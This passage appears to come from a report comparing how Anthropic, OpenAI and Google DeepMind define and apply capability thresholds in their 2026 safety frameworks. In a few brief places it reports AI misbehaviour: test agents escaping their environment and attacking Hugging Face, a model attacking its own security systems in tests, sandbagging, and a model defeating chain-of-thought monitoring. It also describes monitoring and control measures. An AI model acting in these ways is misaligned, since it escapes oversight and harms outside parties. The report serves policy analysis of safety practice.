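| May 2026 | a well-resourced team | replace a world-leading specialist |

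The February entry is based on a summary in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The May wording is still in force, and Anthropic explains it in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. There might be only a few hundred specialists of the kind it would otherwise have to recruit. To meet the threshold, the model must enable the team to do everything such a specialist would make possible, from designing the agent to releasing it, and the weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

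The new wording is more precise about the team, the expert and the baseline, which should help assessors to agree. It also excludes some models that the old wording would have covered. For example, a model might save a capable team two years of work without replacing the specialist the team still needs for one step. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the change "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely. "Revises" is more accurate, because the change can alter a model's tier. Anthropic's reason still has merit. Nearly any strong model will help a team of scientists to some extent, and if the shortage of top experts is what prevents novel weapons, a model that ends that shortage is the one to watch for.

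On June 9, 2026, two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but that it had not crossed CB-2. Both findings can be true under the May wording, because the uplift could be large without replacing the specialist, cover only part of the process, or apply to known weapons rather than novel ones. Under the February wording, significant help for a well-resourced team would have come much closer to crossing the threshold, and the verdict would have depended mostly on whether the weapons were novel.

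The verdict on whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 made less difference to Anthropic's own safeguards than the threshold's name suggests. At CB-2, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to tell policymakers which threats worry it most. It recommends far more to the industry at the same threshold, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Declaring that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would therefore have mattered mainly as a warning to others. The verdict also doesn't reflect the finding about well-resourced actors.

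Testing for CB-2 is also harder than testing for CB-1. A trial like the one with novices would give well-funded teams a harmless substitute for the real problem and compare teams that have the model with similar teams that have a world-leading specialist. Anthropic estimates that there may be only a few hundred such specialists, and evaluators would need some to take part and others to judge the results.

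## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity

Hacking is easier to test than weapon-making because evaluators can put real software on an isolated computer and see whether a model breaks into it. A successful break-in is much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than a good score on a written biology test. Yet OpenAI took more than three weeks to decide whether its model Astra had reached Critical, the company's top level for cybersecurity, and another team could still dispute that decision based on the evidence OpenAI published with it.

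### Four levels become two

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which included doing AI research without people. It planned to run the same tests on a model with and without safeguards. With safeguards on, a model had to score medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further.

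The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the low and medium levels because they had not affected the company's decisions. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

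OpenAI also stopped repeating the tests with safeguards on, an approach it now called flawed. A model trained to refuse could fail every test and still help an attacker who found a jailbreak. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and can release a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though the framework sets no numerical threshold for this.

The cybersecurity definitions also changed. They refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws still unknown to a program's makers, and to "hardened" targets, which roughly means systems set up to resist attack.

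| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes attackers more productive, for example by saving more than 2× the time on key tasks | Dropped |
| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, OR carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets OR by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws |
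| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in all software projects without human help, OR plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

Medium was the only cybersecurity level with a number in it. The new wording of Critical made that level easier to reach, because a model could break into many hardened systems without being able to break into all software. This was probably an improvement, since nobody could test a model on all the world's software and OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that one met the old condition. But the changelog, which lists twelve key changes, doesn't mention the new wording, and the framework's description of the danger still refers to exploits "for all software".

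### Which risks count, and what rivals do

Version 2 also introduced five criteria, all of which a risk must meet for OpenAI to track it most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools such as those of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

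That argument works better for propaganda than for the ability OpenAI used to describe the critical level in 2023, which was convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model with that ability might talk an engineer into handing over a password, which would cause harm quickly. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in a separate document for regulators in California and the European Union. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, notes that OpenAI's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

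Requiring a risk to be measurable makes testing easier, but it can exclude a serious danger just because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI also studies a second list of abilities, for which it sets no High or Critical thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in safety tests than it would in real use. Sandbagging could make the test results for every other ability misleading.

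Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause exists because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But the rival may have few users or may fix its safeguards a month later, and being safer than the least careful company is a weak requirement. The condition about overall risk is therefore the important one, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. The company did not rely on this clause when it explained its decision to release Astra.

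### One result, two verdicts

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, but it must satisfy every part of that condition. Under the first, the model must develop working zero-day exploits without human intervention. The exploits must cover "all severity levels" and succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework doesn't define these terms.

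Suppose a model attacks ten widely used programs with their standard protections turned on. It finds new flaws and writes working exploits for three of them: a browser, an operating system and a mail server. An engineer restarts the model once after a crash.

| Wording | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" | Three major programs are enough | Three out of ten is a minority |
| "Hardened" | Standard protections are enough | The target needs extra defences and staff watching for attacks |
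| "Critical systems" | A browser counts because billions of people use one | Only systems such as power grids and hospitals count |
| "All severity levels" | A model that can exploit the worst flaws can exploit the rest | The model has to demonstrate each level |
| "Without human intervention" | A restart isn't help with the attack | A restart is an intervention |

The first assessor would rate the model Critical and the second would not, though neither has misread the definition. If each assessor independently chose the broader reading of each of the five terms 80% of the time, one assessor would find the condition met 33% of the time (0.8^5), and two would agree on whether it was met only 56% of the time.

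The second condition, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal, requires a different test, such as an attack on a simulated company network. The definition doesn't specify a token budget for such a test, although Anterola and colleagues found that the budget can greatly affect the result. It also doesn't specify whether a simulated network without active defenders counts as a hardened target.

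To rule out Critical, OpenAI must show that a model meets neither condition, because the two are joined by "or". If it is 80% sure about each condition, and the two judgements are independent, it is only 64% sure that the model is below Critical. The true figure is probably higher, since a model that can't find new flaws will struggle with both.

The definition of High has similar gaps. "Reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" are matters of opinion, and the word "including" suggests that a model could qualify in ways other than the two listed. For example, it might remove a bottleneck by writing convincing fraudulent emails in fifty languages.

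OpenAI's procedure for assigning levels doesn't settle these questions. Staff first run automated tests with pre-set scores, called indicative thresholds, which the framework doesn't list. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can order a deeper study, such as an assessment by outside experts. The group also uses "holistic judgment" to reach its verdict. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI says it wants tests with few false alarms (high precision) and few misses (high recall). It can't measure either without knowing which models have really reached the level, and the level's definition allows more than one answer.

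As with Anthropic's written cases, OpenAI can use judgement to discount misleading tests, but another team can't reproduce the verdict unless OpenAI explains its reasoning in detail.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for writing software, was "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on February 5, 2026, and was the first model the company treated as High in this field. The designation was precautionary, like the company's earlier one for biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

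Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful in a post on X, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had shown that the model reached High, which the system card said it had not. The safeguards were the same either way, so the difference matters mainly to people who use the label to judge how fast AI is improving. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, a later model crossed the threshold and the public record dates the crossing too early.

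OpenAI soon extended the High designation beyond specialised coding models. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model it released with safeguards for High cyber capability, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol was also designated High.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. The same degree of doubt had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it did not immediately label Astra as Critical. It continued testing and designated Astra as Critical on September 1, once it believed that the model met the definition.

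OpenAI seems to have applied a different standard of evidence to Critical than to High. It has an obvious incentive to do so, because the framework's table requires it to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, while a High model needs safeguards mainly for release. But OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it announced its doubts, so the delay affected the model's label more than its protections.

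OpenAI gave three main pieces of evidence for the Critical designation:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training.
- The company therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also discovered and used two unknown flaws along the way.
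- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The third piece of evidence is the strongest because it involves both finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected software. It clearly supports the words "zero-day" and "hardened", but gives less support for "many", since the post describes one browser and one operating system. The post also doesn't specify how much the experts helped. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold refers to "many well-protected systems" and omits the requirement that they be critical. The company didn't state which of the two conditions Astra had met, although its evidence mostly concerns the first.

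Under the 2023 wording, this evidence would have fallen far short of the first condition, because success against two targets shows little about "all software projects". OpenAI's verdict depended partly on an edit that it had not listed in its changelog. The verdict may still have been right. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it left out of the post, and a model that can break into a hardened browser by itself deserves strong safeguards whether or not two targets count as "many".

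Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described it as the first model of any kind to pose a "critical" risk, but OpenAI's ratings cover only its own models, so they can't show whether another company had already built one as capable.

OpenAI used the label again on November 5 for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, including 588 that were previously unknown. These results support "many" much better if one counts flaws rather than systems, but they still cover only two pieces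 of software. Since the model "helped" researchers, it was not necessarily working without human intervention.

### What the label changed

At the Critical level, the framework's main text requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as before release. The table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version includes a detailed list of security controls for High but none for Critical.

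On August 7, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met them could continue. On a strict reading, the framework called for a written Critical standard first. OpenAI could reply that the new requirements served as that standard, and that it needed to run the model to test its safeguards. That reply is reasonable, but OpenAI could have avoided the objection by specifying the controls before it needed them.

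It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the label. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

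In direct response to the doubts about Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring on August 7 to every use of the model with tools. It already required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

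OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a vetted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

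OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about how Astra behaves, but it doesn't reduce what the model can do for an attacker who gets past its refusals. OpenAI was right to treat the result as evidence for the safeguards and not as evidence against the Critical rating.

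The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in the requirements below Critical. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. At High, the table of thresholds requires protections against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention training or testing. A developer that reserves its strictest controls on development for the top tier relies on models in the tier below being harmless during testing.

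In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had broken its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on that claim. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

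### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after first saying that Astra might be Critical, the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, which Constantin described as a rewrite. Two weeks later, without having made the update, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing definition.

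A company that revises its rules just as its models reach the top level has the motive and the opportunity to loosen them. But OpenAI also knows far more than it did in 2025 about how such models behave, and rules that cover only deployment would have missed the dangers of that summer. OpenAI applied the old definition to Astra first, which at least avoided the suspicion that it had moved the threshold to suit the model.

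OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, although it has published parts of a new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and wrote that it was working on a framework "to codify these practices". It is unclear whether that framework will be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

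The most substantial publication, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), came out on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI combines four layers of protection: alignment training, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

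The Preparedness Framework required safeguards at Critical without specifying them, and these stages and layers could fill that gap. OpenAI still needs to define High and Critical, because a stage only describes where it is using a model, and how strong the protections must be at each stage depends on what the model can do. But if every frontier model gets isolation, monitoring and a safety review, a disputed rating is less harmful, because those basic protections no longer depend on it.

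OpenAI has also proposed a more numerical kind of threshold for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level. They would base the levels on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

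perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i),

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score.

Two teams that measure perplexity with the same model, text and software should get the same result, but nobody can promise that for tests on "many hardened real-world critical systems". However, perplexity is a weak indicator of hacking ability. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI published for its own models, because it calculated them with internal code.

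## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and the comparison between companies

Google DeepMind defines its cybersecurity threshold by the additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by what the model can do. A model can therefore reach High under OpenAI's framework and remain below the matching level in Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agree about its abilities. Anthropic's current policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

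### Critical levels, tracked levels and alerts

A critical capability level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if its developer added no protections. Google DeepMind identifies each level by tracing the main ways a model could cause such harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical levels, plus two tracked levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

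| Level | What puts a model there | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (critical) | It helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift (critical) | It helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | It can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
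| AI research acceleration (critical) | People have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research automation (critical) | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | It creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | none specified |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control | none specified |

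The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for 2+, which Google DeepMind added. Level 2+ starts from RAND's Level 2 and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These defences might include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a 24-hour incident response team.

The framework doesn't define "severe" or "significant", or describe the reference scenarios. OpenAI gives a rough scale for severe harm. The acceleration level is unusual because it depends on what people have already done with a model, so a model that nobody has used yet can't reach it, however capable it is.

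A model might pass a critical level between two rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities that each kind of attack would need.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed.
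3. They write a response plan, which usually means extra protections.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before release.

Anthropic's old sixfold buffer had the same purpose, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify the size of its own. Under version 3.1, the response plan may also include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggested additional tests in that situation. Moving the threshold makes sense when a test has become too easy to give useful warning, but it also allows the company to respond to an alert by raising the threshold.

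### Four versions in two years

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In it, the company wrote that if protections weren't ready in time, it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols. Version 3.1 omits this statement and instead lists the conditions under which the company will accept a risk and go ahead. The practical difference may be small, since "other protocols" already gave the company an alternative to pausing.

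In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) divided the dangers into misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its own aims. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models that reach the AI research levels (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also removed the "2x" from the definition of accelerated research.

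Version 3.1, published in April 2026, introduced the tracked levels and Security Level 2+. It also turned one critical level, the exploratory Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, into a tracked level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and kept its definition almost word for word. This made the requirements stricter, even though "tracked" sounds milder than "critical". Version 3.0 had no rule for deciding whether the level's risk was acceptable. Under version 3.1, the company must assess the remaining risk periodically and add protections if it finds that risk unacceptable.

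Google DeepMind removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 in the same revision. This level covered models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs and working notes. In the changelog, Google DeepMind mentions that it merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, but not that it dropped this level.

The rule for retesting also became looser. Under version 3.0, an updated model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, it needs one only if the company also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff can therefore skip the full assessment of a much stronger model if they are confident their earlier reasoning still holds. The closest entry in the changelog is "more detail on our risk management process".

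### How the Gemini models were classified

Between 2025 and October 2026, Google DeepMind classified its main Gemini models as follows:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Alert reached; critical level at first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Alert not reached |
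| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert reached, critical level not reached | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | May be approaching the critical level | May be approaching the critical level, for biology |

The first two rows come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which explains the evidence. For cybersecurity, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers, and the company estimated how much of each stage AI could automate. It then tested the models on the skills that such attacks require.

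Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the original test set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, which simulates attacks with several stages. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

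Failing all 13 challenges is decent evidence that a model can't carry out whole attacks alone. If the challenges are representative, a model able to complete one attack in five would fail all 13 only about 5% of the time (0.8^13). But the critical level concerns help to attackers, and a human attacker could do the stage the model fails at and leave the rest to the model. A count of completed attacks doesn't measure this partial automation, which Google DeepMind's own cost estimates allow for.

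The biological classification is harder to interpret because the standard changed between models. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of laboratory biology questions, and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Yet it did not reach the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind explained that its updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new threshold may well be better, because experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers mostly saved time and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. However, anyone comparing the two labels would think that the newer model was less dangerous. The company kept its protections in place as a precaution.

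The manipulation results have a similar problem with baselines. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro was better than a set of flashcards at changing beliefs and behaviour on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its summary, the company emphasises the lack of improvement over earlier models, but this is irrelevant to whether the model has reached the critical level, because that level is defined relative to a world without generative AI.

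The company's wording became less clear in October 2026 with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes its summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, where the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cybersecurity and biology, and the tracked level for stealth. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had a formal designation for models that it could not rule out "being at" a critical level. "Approaching" is weaker, since the alert thresholds are meant to detect models close to a level. The definition of the tracked level for stealth already includes "cannot rule out", so for stealth the company is unsure whether the model is close to a level that is itself defined by uncertainty.

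Google DeepMind added protections for Argon, including a platform that monitors its agents. One monitoring method is to read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. Six months earlier, the company had removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which described a similar danger.

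### One ability under three policies

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Results collected by Anterola and colleagues make it possible to compare models from two companies on the same task:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks | Label for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | High, as a precaution |
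| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | No threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | No threshold |

In each pair, the model with the label did no better than the one without it. The gap between two and six full attacks could be chance, since equally able models would differ by at least that much in roughly one in six comparisons. But the labels would be just as inconsistent if the two models were equally able. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High.

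Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described the danger of sophisticated cyberattacks but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without deciding either. Anthropic continued to test for cyberattack abilities and could still add protections, but no test result would require it to do so.

Google DeepMind has a cybersecurity threshold, and Anterola and colleagues think it describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High. They also point out that a model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's. As an invented example, suppose a model can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected company network, which is one of OpenAI's examples of High. Before the model exists, criminals attempt 1,000 such attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, so the annual damage is $200 million.

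- If only the existing criminals use the model, and it raises their success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $300 million. The model has added $100 million.
- If the model also attracts newcomers, so that there are 50,000 attempts a year at the same 3%, the damage rises to $15 billion. The model has added $14.8 billion.

If "severe scale" means $1 billion, the model is below Google DeepMind's critical level in the first case and above it in the second. Under OpenAI's framework it is High in both cases, because its abilities are the same. OpenAI's approach is easier to test because evaluators can observe an attack on a network, whereas Google DeepMind's requires them to guess how many criminals will use the model. But Google DeepMind's approach focuses more directly on harm, which matters more because an impressive ability that adds little harm does not need expensive protection.

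Conversely, a model that only helped with common scams would be a poor fit for the two examples in OpenAI's definition of High, but it might still reach Google DeepMind's level. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, 73% of it from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. These figures rest on the researchers' own assumptions, but they suggest that a model that only helped with scams could reach the level if Google DeepMind added up small crimes across the world. It would not reach the level if the company counted only single disasters, and the framework doesn't specify which method applies.

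Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) nevertheless described an "emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds" in February, the same month Anthropic removed its unfinished cyber threshold. The industry may have agreed on which dangers matter, but it hadn't adopted common thresholds.

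The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike, since all three concern help for people with limited skills or resources. But the baselines differ: OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses those available in 2023, and Google DeepMind uses the absence of generative AI. The thresholds can also be hard to apply. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold.

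In 2025, all three companies had a model that they couldn't rule out had reached their biological threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their precautionary designations, while Google DeepMind concluded after further analysis that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its threshold. The models may have differed in capability, or the companies may have required different amounts of evidence to conclude that a model was below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because companies rarely run their tests on one another's models.

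### What a count of common elements can show

METR's review of twelve safety policies in December 2025 counted which elements they had in common. Anterola and colleagues report the totals:

| Element | Policies that have it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Requirements for how often to test | 9 of 12 |
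| Accountability mechanisms | 12 of 12 |

The count shows that most of these developers accept the basic design of an if-then commitment, but not whether their commitments are equally strong. A policy adds one to the total whether its threshold is precise or vague, and METR stressed that every policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk. The totals also predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its broader commitment to pause. A later count could still include Anthropic among the developers with conditions for halting development, because its policy retains the two narrow situations in which it must delay.

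### Comparing a model with its rivals

Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for deciding whether a model has reached a misuse level. Its decision to release a model depends partly on a different baseline, the models that rivals have already made public. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends for a level if comparable public models have weaker security. Unlike OpenAI, which has a similar clause, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to announce when it does this.

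Alaga and Chen criticised this kind of comparison in 2025 because it lets the accepted level of risk rise. For example, three companies might each release a model only if it adds no more than $100 million of expected harm a year to what is already public. If each company released two models a year and every model added exactly that amount, the total after one year would be $600 million, although no company had broken its rule. If they all measured from a world without AI and applied the same limit to the total, only the first release would pass. A company can also relax its safeguards because of a rival, and the rival can then cite that change to justify relaxing its own.

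The companies argue that a developer can't prevent much harm by withholding something that criminals can get elsewhere. Google DeepMind adds that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders, who could use it to find and fix security flaws. The conditions in OpenAI's clause should also limit the upward drift.

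This argument is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers and can still improve its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework allows the comparison in both cases, but only as one of several considerations, along with the effectiveness of the company's own protections and the number of people who will have access. A fair assessment would report both the harm that the release adds to what rivals offer and the total harm compared with a world without such models. The first figure helps to judge a single release, but only the second can show that risk is building up across the industry.

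### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess models against those thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to base their risk tiers at least partly on capabilities, and to keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated their framework.

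These duties make label drift easier to trace, but they don't make companies' thresholds consistent. The Californian law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, but leaves each developer to decide which abilities would create that risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework but not for falling short of a common minimum, because none exists. That gives companies a reason to prefer vague thresholds, since it is hard to prove that a developer has broken a rule that doesn't define "severe".

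## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Unlike many capability thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number. Under the wording in force since July 2026, one way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic published two seemingly opposite verdicts on consecutive days.

Anthropic has this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human help, and those successors do the same.

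### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerating AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels; the lower one is called AI R&D-4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
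| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as progress in AI capabilities |
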